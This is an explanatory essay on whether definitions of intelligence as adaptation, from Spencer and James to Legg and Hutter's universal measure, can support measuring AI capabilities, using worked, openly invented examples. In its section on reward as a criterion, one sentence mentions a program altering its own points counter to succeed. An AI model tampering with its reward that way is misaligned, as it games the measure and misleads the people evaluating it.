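# Can definitions of intelligence as adaptation support the measurement of AI capabilities?

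## Intelligence defined as fit with an environment

Many definitions of intelligence, in both psychology and artificial intelligence (AI), are based on how well an agent fits its environment or succeeds in it. An agent here is anything that takes in information and acts on it, whether an animal, a person or a computer program. Because these definitions don't refer to brains, language or schoolwork, they appeal to people who want to compare very different agents. But they leave open what a tester must settle before measuring intelligence as adaptation.

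A convenient name for such definitions is correspondence definitions, after the word that the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer chose for the match between what goes on inside an organism and what goes on around it. (The correspondence theory of truth, which concerns statements and facts, is a separate matter.)

### Spencer's stag

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1855), Spencer set out to describe life and mind in the same terms. His shortest definition of life is "the continuous adjustment of internal relations to external relations", and he meant it to cover both a leaf taking up carbon and a navigator working out a position at sea.

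One of his examples is a stag that catches a deer-stalker's scent and darts away. In the stag's surroundings, a certain smell is related to certain dangerous actions. Inside the stag, a matching relation links the impression the smell makes to the movements that carry the animal out of danger. The adjustment is the match between these two relations, not the running itself.

Spencer needed this structure to exclude mere reactions. A storm-glass, an instrument whose liquid forms crystals when the weather is about to turn, also changes along with its environment, but Spencer denied that this was correspondence. He used symbols to explain why. Suppose a change A in the environment causes a further change *a*. In the storm-glass, A produces some change B, and the process stops there. In an organism, A produces an inner change C, and C then produces *c*, which agrees with *a* in time, place or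 intensity. For the stag, A is the hunter's approach, *a* the attack, C the impression of the scent and *c* the flight. Correspondence in this strict sense involves preparing for something that has not happened yet.

In *Spencer's version*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (1996) cautiously credits Spencer with being the first to build a theory of mind's place in nature around the complexity of the environment. Spencer's definition fared much better than his reputation, which Godfrey-Smith says "fell like a stone" soon after 1900.

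### A scale of degrees without units

Spencer held that the degree of life varies with the degree of correspondence between an organism and its environment. Perfect correspondence would mean "eternal existence and universal knowledge". A yeast cell, which responds only to the fluid touching its surface, ranks near the bottom of the scale. Spencer described several ways in which correspondence increases between these two levels.

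An organism's fit with its environment grows in space as the organism comes to respond to things further away. A polyp stirs only when something touches it, while a carrier pigeon finds its way home from a hundred miles away and astronomers study the stars. The fit also grows in time. A heron hunting a fish responds to events that last seconds, a dog hides a bone for when it is next hungry, and people plant trees that will not bear fruit for a generation. Spencer used "speciality" to mean how closely an action suits the particular circumstance. A pursued flea leaps at random, a fish swims away from the threat, and a deer runs from an animal that barks but not from one that bleats.

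Generality means responding to relations that hold across things that look different, such as the relation between bulk and weight. Spencer thought it came late, because an organism must first learn to separate properties from the objects that have them. He admitted that it is hard to observe, since it only modifies acts that have other causes. He explained complexity with the example of an archer, who aims above the target to allow for the arrow's fall. Some fish knock insects out of the air with jets of water, and their aim is just as special as the archer's, but Spencer ranked the archer higher because he took the fish's shot to be an automatic link between sight and muscle. On this view, two agents can hit the target equally often and still differ in the complexity he wanted to measure.

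Two further kinds of growth make the elaborate adjustments possible. Co-ordination combines many impressions and acts correctly, as when a physician considers past symptoms, present symptoms and general truths together before prescribing. Integration fuses such combinations through practice, until a reader takes in a twelve-letter word as quickly as a single letter.

Spencer's account provides a rough scale, since we can often say that one creature has more than another along a single dimension. But he supplied neither a unit nor a way to convert between dimensions, so the scale can't rank two creatures when each is ahead on a different dimension. For example, it gives no way to decide how many miles of homing flight equal a year's foresight.

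Spencer ran into the problem himself with the tortoise, which far outlives the dog although it does much less in any given hour. Its shell protects it, so it has less need to respond. Spencer answered that his law holds on either view. If long existence counts as a high degree of life, then a long run of correspondences must also count as a high degree of correspondence. Anyone who ranks the dog first for its activity does so because its correspondences are faster and more complex. This is a fair defence of the law, but it makes the law compatible with both rankings. Someone still has to decide whether duration or complexity matters more before ranking the two animals.

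The environment raises a similar problem. Spencer remarked that the environment of an internal parasite hardly extends beyond the body of its host. The parasite may respond to most of what affects it there, so it does well if fit means the share of relevant changes an organism can respond to, but badly if fit means the number of them. Spencer generally used the number, and so ranked land animals above sea creatures, but the ordinary meaning of "fit" suits the share at least as well.

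A scale this loose also left plenty of room for prejudice. In his chapter on complexity, Spencer ranked human races by their supposed capacity for complex thought, relying on remarks by travellers and teachers. He conceded that one of these reports might be suspected of partisan bias but used it anyway. He had not specified any observation that could have counted against the ranking.

### The same idea in one sentence

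*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, lists some seventy definitions, a large share of which resemble Spencer's. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defines successful intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in life, within your sociocultural context. His earlier work counted choosing and reshaping an environment along with adapting to it, so emigrating can be an intelligent act. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Legg and Hutter define it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and they also turned this definition into a formula.

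In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet shifts the emphasis from succeeding to learning how to succeed. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills over some scope of tasks. He treats skill itself as merely a product of intelligence, and one that developers can produce by supplying enough prior knowledge or training data.

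Like Spencer's, each of the four definitions has an agent, surroundings that make demands on it, and a standard for how well the agent meets those demands. Legg and Hutter note in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that practically all definitions involve an individual interacting with an external environment, problem or situation. They add that the emphasis on learning implies an environment the individual does not fully know beforehand. But the standards differ a good deal. Spencer's examples are mostly about staying alive, Sternberg's standard is achieving whatever the person wants, and Chollet's is gaining new skills.

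Not every definition treats intelligence as fit with an environment. Legg and Hutter's collection also includes Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" and Edwin Boring's notorious proposal that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Definitions based on adaptation continue to appear, however. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence as the capacity of an adaptive system with limited energy, time and memory to build internal structure that improves its prediction, control and robustness "across a range of environments".

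The computer scientist Paul Rosenbloom (2026), in *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, goes further and tentatively proposes adaptivity as the essence of intelligence in general. He finds that existing definitions describe different things. Some concern rational choice in the present moment, others add improvement over a lifetime, and others require a long list of capacities that includes language, feelings and collaboration. Adaptivity is what remains after he sets aside most of these differences, and a definition that abstract gives a tester very little guidance on what to measure.

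In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) raises a related worry, drawing on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted scientific definitions to be exact. Chen thinks words such as "broad", "deep" and "complex" count against a definition because readers can interpret them as they please. The word "wide" in Legg and Hutter's sentence seems to have the same problem, at least until their formula replaces it.

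### The open terms

Correspondence definitions have four open terms, which are parts that someone must fill in before the definitions can yield a score.

- By what criterion does the agent succeed? The criterion of success may be survival, reward, completed tasks or the agent's own wishes. William James, an early admirer of Spencer who later turned against him, objected to the silence on this point.
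- In which environments, and with what weighting? The environment class is the set of environments or tasks over which success counts, and the weighting is how much each contributes to the total. Chollet calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective".
- From which priors and experience? Priors are the knowledge and skills that an agent has before it meets the test. Experience is the data, practice or interaction that it uses to acquire a skill.
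- Which system is the agent? Spencer described measuring instruments as "supplementary senses" and tools as "supplementary limbs", which makes it uncertain where the organism stops. With an AI model the same doubt attaches to the harness, the software around the model during a test, which controls its memory, tools and inputs.

Mazes give a simple illustration. *The ontological status of behaviour* recounts that they have served as a quantitative test of animal learning since the psychologist Willard Small introduced them for rats. The following case and its figures are invented.

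A tester builds two mazes with food at the end of each. One is a dark tunnel with many turns, and the other is a brightly lit set of partitions with coloured panels marking the right doors. A rat and a pigeon each make ten runs in each maze. The rat reaches the food nine times in the dark maze and five times in the lit one, while the pigeon reaches it three times in the dark maze and eight times in the lit one. Over all twenty runs, the rat reaches the food 14 times and the pigeon 11 times.

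Each run takes the rat a minute and the pigeon twenty seconds. Beforehand, 200 practice runs had raised the rat's total from 12 to 14, and 40 had raised the pigeon's from 3 to 11. With a small lamp on its back, the pigeon finds the food in the dark maze eight times out of ten.

| Open term | The tester's choice | Rat | Pigeon | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | Runs that end at the food, mazes weighted equally | 14 of 20 | 11 of 20 | Rat |
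| Criterion of success | Food found per minute of running | 0.70 | 1.65 | Pigeon |
| Environment class | The lit maze only | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | Pigeon |
| Priors and experience | Successes gained per 100 practice runs | 1 | 20 | Pigeon |
| System | The pigeon carries its lamp | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 | Pigeon |

Changing the weight given to each maze can reverse the result, even if both mazes stay in the test. If the lit maze has weight *w* and the dark maze 1 − *w*, the rat scores 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* and the pigeon scores 0.3(1 − *w*) + 0.8*w*. Their scores are equal at *w* = 2/3, and the pigeon scores higher when *w* is above that.

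None of these choices is a mistake. Someone who needs an animal to send down a dark pipe tomorrow should go by the rat's nine runs out of ten, and can ignore the head start that rats have as burrowing animals. That head start matters to someone who wants to know which animal learns faster. The animals behave the same way whichever question the tester is asking, but "the better adapted animal" doesn't refer to either of them until the tester has specified the question.

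### Evaluations, constructs and validity

People who design tests of AI systems face these choices too. A capability evaluation is a test meant to show what an AI system can do, such as repair faulty software or solve unfamiliar puzzles. Its score reflects a particular choice for each open term, whether or not anyone wrote those choices down.

A construct is the attribute that a test's makers want to measure, such as reasoning or intelligence. Nobody observes a construct directly. A tester sees how many puzzles a test taker solved and infers from that whether the test taker reasons well.

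Construct validity is how well evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the construct. Theorists disagree about what that support must consist of. Chollet observes that psychometrics, the branch of psychology concerned with mental tests, establishes validity by showing that scores predict success in activities people value, such as schooling. He concludes that a "valid" measure of intelligence makes sense only relative to human values.

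A score can be clearly defined and still lack construct validity. Suppose the tester in the maze example fixes every open term in advance, and the rat again reaches the food 14 times out of 20. If the tester then discovers that the rat was following its own scent trail from the practice runs, the score of 14 is still correct, but it is no longer good evidence that the rat can remember places.

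## What counts as success

The tester in the maze example counted food, which was an easy choice because hungry rats and pigeons both look for it. Spencer's definition doesn't specify what to count, so it gives no standard for telling a good adjustment from a bad one. In *Remarks on Spencer's Definition of Mind as Correspondence* (1878), the American psychologist and philosopher William James argued that Spencer relied on such a standard without stating it.

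### James's argument

James objected to only part of Spencer's project. He had begun teaching a Harvard course on Spencer's *Principles of Psychology* in 1875, as Baiardi (2012) recounts in *Intentionality, Fitness and Evolution in William James's Pragmatism*. In a letter to his publisher, James explained that he did not mind Spencer's emphasis on the environment but objected that Spencer ignored "the glaring and patent fact of subjective interests". For James, interests are whatever a creature cares about, and they direct its attention to some parts of its surroundings and let it ignore the rest.

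The argument starts from the claim that correspondence with the outer world is not enough to define mental action. In a variation on Spencer's example of the stag, a second stag catches the same scent but walks towards the hunter, reaching him just as he raises his gun. Its movements match the attack in time and place at least as closely as the first stag's flight does, and both animals respond to a sign of something that hasn't happened yet. If correspondence were all that mattered, the two responses would be equally intelligent.

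The difference between them is that the first stag lives. So Spencer's definition works only if the reader adds survival as the goal, which Spencer had not done openly. Teleology is explanation in terms of purposes, and James thought it was useless to "hoodwink teleology out of sight by saying nothing about it".

Once survival is stated openly as the standard of success, it needs a defence, and James didn't think it had one. People care about other things too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William James* quotes his list, which includes affection, play, art, philosophy, religious feeling and wit. James held that some or all of these are necessary "to make the notion of mere existence tolerable". By measuring minds against survival alone, Spencer "merely takes sides with the telos he happens to prefer" (*telos* is Greek for an end). Spencer had presented his own view of what ought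 to matter as a description of how minds work.

Survival is necessary for pursuing any other interest, so a defender of Spencer can answer that it isn't like the others. But a condition of success isn't necessarily a measure of it. A pianist has to be alive to give a concert, yet nobody judges the playing by how long the pianist lives. People also give up some safety for other things, as climbers do to reach a summit. Anyone who scores minds by survival alone has to count every such choice as a mistake.

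James also considered a definition in which a social being's environment includes other people's interests. Someone poorly suited to the natural world may then survive by supplying what others want. Under this longer formula, an excellent mind conforms both to the facts of nature and "to the ideal wants of the individual's fellows", always in ways that promote survival or physical prosperity. Baiardi regards this as a true modification of Spencer's formula. It explains how a frail comedian can make a living. But the last clause keeps survival as the test, so being funny counts only as a means of survival.

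James did not propose a better goal to replace survival. He thought that people settle conflicts between values *ambulando*, "by walking", through experience rather than by definition. The true formula, he wrote, will be the one that proves to have "the most massive destiny". This is oddly close to the view he was attacking, since it lets ideals compete and favours whichever lasts. But James gave the mind "a vote" in the outcome, which he thought Spencer had settled in advance.

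### Vague but fertile

Twelve years later, James came back to Spencer's formula in the first chapter of his own book, also called *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He called the formula "vagueness incarnate" but also "immensely more fertile" than the older psychology, which had treated the soul as self-sufficient. He thought that some vagueness goes best with fertility at a certain stage of a science, and that few recent formulas had done psychology more real service "of a rough sort". Spencer had put the mind back in an environment that it acts on and that acts on it. This is a good reason to do research in Spencer's spirit, but it doesn't show that the formula can measure anything.

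James then gave a sharper test for whether a mind is present at all. He took the pursuit of future ends, together with a choice of means, as the mark of mind. Iron filings fly towards a magnet, but if someone covers its poles with a card, they press against the card forever. Romeo climbs the wall between himself and Juliet. Air bubbles rising through water stay trapped beneath an upturned jar, while a frog trapped there explores until it finds its way down and around the rim. Romeo and the frog vary their path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings and bubbles follow a fixed path that may or may not reach it.

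An act doesn't pass this test just by being useful. Digestion is useful to an animal, but most people suppose that it runs automatically. Physiologists tested whether a useful act had a purpose by changing the animal's means of performing it and watching whether the result stayed the same. A headless frog wipes acid off its right knee with its right foot. When experimenters cut off that foot, the frog often used the left one instead. Some of James's contemporaries concluded that the frog's spinal cord had intelligence. James reported their reasoning to show which test they were using, and did not decide whether they were right.

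This approach avoids the fault James found in Spencer because it works for any end. Romeo passes the test, although his pursuit of Juliet does nothing for his survival. But the test only detects that an agent has an end. It doesn't rank agents with different ends, so deciding whether Romeo or the frog is more intelligent requires a common standard.

### Biological fitness

Biological fitness seems a suitable standard because biologists can estimate it and it applies to every living thing. It covers reproduction as well as survival. An organism's actual reproductive success is the number of offspring it leaves. Its expected reproductive success is the average number that organisms of its type would leave in its environment. If *p*(*k*) is the probability of leaving *k* offspring, this average is the sum of *k* × *p*(*k*) over every possible *k*.

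Actual success can differ from expected success because of luck. In an invented case, a green beetle living on green leaves has a one in two chance of escaping the birds, and a brown beetle on the same leaves has a one in four chance. Any beetle that escapes leaves four offspring, so the green beetle's expected success is two offspring and the brown beetle's is one. Then a falling branch kills the green beetle before it breeds, and the brown one survives and breeds. Judged by actual success, the brown beetle was better adapted, although it was less suited to the leaves.

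Defining adaptation by actual success also makes the claim that the adapted survive and multiply circular. If "better adapted" just means "leaves more offspring", the claim is that organisms which leave more offspring leave more offspring. No observation could contradict this, and it doesn't explain why green beetles spread. Defining adaptation by expected success makes the claim testable. A biologist can predict from the colour of the leaves and the eyesight of the birds that green beetles will leave about twice as many young, and observation could show that the prediction is wrong.

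Defining intelligence as actual success creates the same problem. An agent's intelligence can no longer explain its success, because the two words now mean the same thing. Pei Wang's definition avoids this problem differently. Chen reports that Wang applies "adaptation" more to the effort than to the outcome, so an agent can make the best use of what it has and still fail.

Even expected success depends on the period over which it is measured. Suppose good and bad years alternate. A plant of a steady type leaves two descendants every year, while a plant of a risky type leaves four in a good year and an average of half a descendant in a bad one. Over a single year picked at random, the risky type has the higher expected success, 2.25 against 2. But over two years, a steady plant's line grows fourfold (2 × 2), while a risky plant's line only doubles (4 × 0.5). Biologists predicting which type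 will spread have good reasons to prefer the longer period, but someone with a different question may need the shorter one.

A more serious difficulty is that fitness often has little to do with intelligence. Some viruses infect several species, and tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, withstand freezing and high pressure. Chen gives these as examples of strong adaptation in things that people usually credit with little or no intelligence. Migrating birds succeed partly through instinct. Intelligence can also lower fitness, as when a couple plan carefully to have no children and succeed.

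Fitness therefore fixes one part of Spencer's definition by replacing a loose idea with a quantity that observers can estimate, so a claim about which organism is better adapted can be shown to be wrong. But fitness gives no reason why a person, or a psychologist studying that person, should treat reproduction as the goal.

### Changing the environment instead of oneself

Defining success as survival or fitness assumes that the environment is a fixed set of demands that an organism has to meet. The American philosopher John Dewey rejected this assumption. He accepted that thought responds to patterns in experience, but stressed that it also transforms external affairs, and therefore later experiences. Godfrey-Smith (1996), in *The question of correspondence*, considers this the deepest difference between Dewey and Spencer, and sides with Dewey. Dewey also wanted to give up the idea of correspondence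 altogether, because he thought philosophers invent a gulf between mind and world and then invent magical relations to cross it.

James had also held, according to *Introduction to William James*, that the mind helps an individual adjust to existing surroundings and, perhaps more importantly, change them to suit the individual's ends. Sternberg calls changing the environment "shaping", and Wang also counts adapting the environment to the agent's desires as adaptation. Chen cites a survey in which 56% of respondents, who included researchers and AI engineers, agreed with Wang's definition, more than agreed with any of the eight others. Many specialists therefore endorse a definition under which an agent can fit its environment better without changing itself.

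When an agent can change its environment, it is unclear which environment to use as the standard. Suppose two farmers live in a dry valley (the figures are invented). One learns to grow millet and harvests 60 sacks. The other digs a channel from the river and harvests 90 sacks of rice, a crop that would have yielded 10 without the channel. The millet farmer ranks first if we test their crops in the original valley, by 60 sacks to 10, but the rice farmer ranks first if we test them in the valley with the channel, by 90 to 60. If the channel drains the millet farmer's well, that farmer's fit to the environment goes down even though the farmer has done nothing differently.

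An agent can also score well by retreating to a place where hardly anything happens, or by making its surroundings so simple that almost any behaviour suits them. Its inner relations may then match its outer ones perfectly. Whether this is success depends on the agent's goals, so the degree of match can't be the final standard.

A tester can deal with most of this by separating the state of an environment from the rules for how it changes. The channel changes the state of the valley, but not the rule that water runs downhill. If the tester gives both farmers the same dry valley at the start, lets them do as they like, and counts sacks at the end of the year, then digging a channel is one way of getting a harvest. The tester is now measuring sacks instead of fit, and still has to decide whether to subtract the sacks that the neighbour lost.

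### What minds are for

The most promising modern defence of Spencer is what Godfrey-Smith calls the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to enable an organism to deal with the complexity of its environment. This keeps the environment at the centre of the theory but doesn't use correspondence as a score. Baiardi, drawing on Godfrey-Smith, credits Spencer with first proposing the thesis and James and Dewey with developing it. Dealing with complexity can include changing it, so Dewey's objection to a one-sided view of the environment doesn't count against the thesis in this form.

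The thesis also raises the question of when cognition is worth having, which Spencer's scale did not address. A simple model gives an idea of the answer. Suppose a pond is safe on a share *p* of days, where *p* is more than half, and holds a predator on the rest. A snail gains one unit by feeding on a safe day or hiding on a dangerous one, and otherwise gains nothing. If it always feeds, it gains an average of *p* units a day. If it smells the water first to decide whether to feed or hide, it gains an average of *r* − *c*, where *r* is the share of days on which the smell is a correct guide and *c* is the number of units the extra nerves use each day.

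Smelling the water benefits the snail only when *r* − *c* is greater than *p*. If the pond is safe on 90% of days and the smell is right on 85%, the snail does better by always feeding, even when *c* is zero. If the pond is safe on only 60% of days, the snail does better by acting on the same smell whenever *c* is below 0.25. So a varied environment favours a cleverer animal only if the variation matters to the animal and produces signs the animal can detect.

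In 1981, before Godfrey-Smith's book, the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a difficulty for this evolutionary approach. According to Baiardi, Fodor worried that a psychology of concrete relations between organisms and their environments would be barely achievable, because there are overwhelmingly many such relations. Baiardi answers with James's concept of interest. An organism doesn't have to keep up with everything around it, because its interests limit its attention to a few useful or dangerous things.

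This answer is reasonable, but it concedes most of James's point, because which complexities an organism has to deal with now depends on what matters to it. The snail model also depends on values, since its conclusion follows only after someone has decided that a safe meal and an escape are worth one unit each. If natural selection shaped an organism, biologists can try to find those values by studying its reproduction. The thesis can then explain why cognition evolved in that species. It doesn't follow that more of the same capacity is better, or that an organism built by other means has the same goals.

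### Agents that have nothing to survive for

Unlike organisms, AI systems don't starve or have offspring. Staying in operation may help a system finish a task, but survival is then only a means to that end. People therefore have to supply the criterion of success. The main candidates are a reward set by the designer, the users' goals, and economic value.

A reward is a number, such as points in a game, that a designer assigns to outcomes and a program learns to increase. Legg and Hutter's universal measure uses reward as its criterion of success. The advantage of this criterion is that everyone can see the number. Chen thinks it works well for comparing one AI agent with another, or one person with another, as when two stock traders compare profits at the end of the day. He thinks it works less well for comparing people with machines. In a puzzle game, the program pursues a high score, while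 a person may accept a lower score for a more enjoyable game. The difference in their scores then partly reflects their different goals.

Using the player's own inner reward would avoid that unfairness, but Chen points out that nobody can readily measure a person's inner reward or convert it into a program's. A designer's score can also fail to capture what the designer wanted. For example, a program that alters its own points counter succeeds completely by the stated criterion.

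Meeting users' goals is closer to what most people want from a program. This standard resembles Sternberg's, except that the goals belong to someone other than the agent. An evaluator has to decide which users to count and whether to go by what they ask for, what they accept or what they would want if they knew more. A user may be delighted with a confident answer that is wrong. A program also looks more successful when its users make modest requests than when they make difficult ones.

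Economic value, the criterion in OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, makes different tasks comparable by putting a price on each. But prices depend on scarcity and on how much money buyers have, as well as on how hard the work is. Suppose two programs each try to repair the same 100 faults in a company's accounting software. Users accept 60 of program A's repairs, 20 to payroll and 40 to the display. They accept 70 of program B's, 10 to payroll and 60 to the display. A display repair is worth £20.

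| Criterion of success | Program A | Program B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward: repairs that pass automatic checks | 90 | 80 | A |
| Users' goals: repairs that users accept | 60 | 70 | B |
| Economic value, with payroll repairs at £200 each | £4,800 | £3,200 | A |
| Economic value, with payroll repairs at £30 each | £1,400 | £1,500 | B |

The programs do the same work in the last two rows. Only the price of a payroll repair has changed, and programs like these might well be the reason it fell. Program A's work has become less valuable economically, but it would be strange to say that program A has become less intelligent.

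Chen describes another way to apply adaptation to machines, which he says is widely used. The tester treats an expansion in the range of tasks an AI agent has learned as evidence of adaptation. In his example, a person and an AI system both train on recognising faces in Japan. If both then correctly recognise faces in the United States, the Netherlands or Kenya, both have adapted to the new environment. This method doesn't require pretending that the machine wants to live, and it tests the person and the machine in the same way. Chen thinks it can be quite exact, within the limits of the tasks tested.

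But even with a wider range of tasks, the tester has to decide what counts as recognising a face before counting the places where the system can do it. A system can wrongly match two different people or fail to match two pictures of the same person. The first error may let an impostor through a border gate, while the second may be more annoying in a family photo album. A system that often matches different people but rarely misses a true match could pass in Kenya by the album's standard and fail there by the border's.

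Chen himself rejects adaptation as the best definition of intelligence. He thinks it is too broad, and that successful adaptation is more a result of intelligence than its definition. He considers counting only adaptations that come from an agent's own beliefs and desires, a change James might have liked, but finds that this makes the definition less exact and harder to test. He prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. The word "benefit" raises James's question to Spencer again, since a prediction may benefit a user, a company or the agent itself without benefiting all of them.

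### Facts and preferences

Many of these questions are factual and can be investigated, including whether the stag escaped, how many young the green beetles can expect to leave, and how many repairs the users accepted. What an agent is trying to do is also a factual question, at least when an observer can block its path and see whether it finds another, as James proposed. Testers can find out whether one criterion is a good proxy for another. If repairs that pass the automatic checks nearly always satisfy users, the choice between those two criteria will rarely matter, though it matters a good deal in the invented example.

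No such investigation could have shown James that survival is worth more than art, or show a company that its users' wishes should outweigh its revenue. These are preferences about what is worth achieving and for whom. Choosing the period over which to count offspring, or how many false alarms to accept for each impostor stopped, involves both facts and preferences. Once someone has said what the count is for, there may be a right answer. If a border agency wants above all to stop impostors, its engineers can test which system lets the fewest through at a tolerable rate of false alarms. The agency must still decide what rate is tolerable, and travellers may disagree with its choice.

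## Which environments count, and how much

Even if testers agree to measure success by reward, they must decide which environments to include and how to combine the results, because an agent can earn a lot of reward in one environment and very little in another. Legg and Hutter designed their universal measure to settle both questions without favouring any species or culture. It includes every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler environments more weight.

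### The universal measure

*Universal Intelligence* puts the whole definition into one line:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives a probability for each possible observation and reward.
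- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment in the class, which contains all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
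- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

An environment can be any game, puzzle or workplace that a program could simulate. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins each round, and the agent wins them if it correctly guesses how many heads will come up. With fair coins, the agent does best to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

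A tester also has to weigh early reward against late reward. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the steady agent leads by 90 to 36, but the explorer overtakes it after round 640. Legg and Hutter avoid setting a relative weight for early and late reward by admitting only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1. Each environment's rewards then determine how much early and late reward count, so the tester still makes this choice when choosing the environment class.

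Kolmogorov complexity is easiest to illustrate with strings of digits. A short program can print a trillion zeros by repeating one instruction. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no such shortcut, so the shortest program that prints them has to contain nearly the whole list. In the formula, each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight. An environment that needs a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.

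Equal weights wouldn't work, because there are infinitely many computable environments and their weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its fifth is 58. Test-takers get credit for answering 10, so intelligence tests already reward the use of Occam's razor.

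Good reasoning doesn't guarantee success. In another of their examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes one after another and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note whenever the player says yes. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner shoots the player. Someone who hadn't spotted the pattern might have said no and lived. The universal measure includes environments like this one, but gives them less weight because they need longer programs than games in which the pattern simply continues. Good reasoning therefore still helps on average.

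The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. A very complex environment can still be very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

Nobody can compute the sum exactly. Finding *K* for an environment requires finding a program that describes it and ruling out every shorter program. Some shorter programs keep running without giving a result, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop. So a tester who finds a short program knows only that *K* is no larger than that program's length. Researchers who have built practical tests from the formula replace *K* with something they can calculate, and test on a sample of environments.

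One can still rank some agents by reasoning about the formula. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, to score very low, since chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue does nothing useful in the rest. Even a crude program that records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation should score higher. This program fails when the reward comes from alternating between "up" and "down", because it doesn't connect its current action with its previous one. A version that remembers two steps finds the pattern and should rank higher.

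AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score because it uses the same weights as the formula. It considers every computable environment it might be in, starts with the probabilities 2^(−*K*(*μ*)), updates them with experience, and always picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. Nobody could build AIXI, since it too is uncomputable.

### When the weights decide the winner

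Changing the weights reversed the ranking of the rat and the pigeon, but some rankings stay the same whatever the weights. Another invented case has just three environments: a maze, a card game and a trading game. Three agents earn the following rewards in them, and two testers weight the environments differently.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Maze tester's weight | Card tester's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
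| Maze | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Card game | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Trading game | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Total with the maze tester's weights | 0.5625 | 0.475 | 0.775 | | |
| Total with the card tester's weights | 0.3375 | 0.6 | 0.71875 | | |

For the maze tester, agent A's total is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 1/8 = 0.5625, ahead of agent B's 0.475. For the card tester, agent B leads with 0.6 to agent A's 0.3375.

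Agent C comes first for both testers, and would for any tester who used positive weights, because it earns more than either A or B in all three environments. So testers can disagree about the weights and still agree on some comparisons. Arbitrary weights are a reason to doubt a ranking only if other reasonable weights would change it.

Testers can also agree on a ranking without agreeing on exact weights. If the weights add up to 1, agent A beats agent B whenever the maze's weight is above 6/11, and B wins whenever it is below 1/6. The split between cards and trading affects the result only when the maze's weight is between those limits. So two testers who disagree about the trading game's weight will still both rank A above B if each gives the maze at least 60% of the total.

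### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid this kind of disagreement by deriving the weights from program length. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Describing the chess environment takes only a few bits in a language with a built-in command for chess, and many more in a language without one. The reference machine is the universal computer, or in effect the programming language, that fixes these lengths.

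The usual answer to this worry is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it has a suitable translation program. If that program is *c* bits long, moving from one machine to the other adds at most *c* bits to the complexity of any string or environment, and *c* is the same for all of them. Mathematicians therefore often treat Kolmogorov complexity as nearly independent of the machine.

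The theorem limits how much the weights can change between testers, but it does not guarantee that agents will keep the same ranking. The maze tester's weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 correspond to programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the card tester's weights of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4 correspond to programs of 3, 1 and 2 bits. The lengths differ by at most two bits between the testers, which allows a weight to change by a factor of up to four, and this is enough to reverse the ranking of agents A and B. A translator of 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, allows a factor of about 10^30.

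A constant of 100 bits can matter a lot in the intelligence formula, because the simplest environments have the largest weights and the programs that describe them may be far shorter than 100 bits. In other uses of Kolmogorov complexity, the constant hardly matters. It is a tiny fraction of a string that is billions of bits long. When a program predicts the next digit in a sequence, changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, which become a negligible share of the predictions as the sequence grows.

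Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if testers chose among simple reference machines. They also reported that the ranking of their own simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of reference machine. They listed the measure as "objective" despite this dependence because, they said, it doesn't rely on subjective criteria.

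Eight years later, Hutter took a harsher view. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the choice of machine can give almost any agent a very high intelligence score and can give AIXI a very low one. ("Prior" here means the probabilities that an agent or a measure initially assigns to environments, not knowledge and skills in general.) They concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

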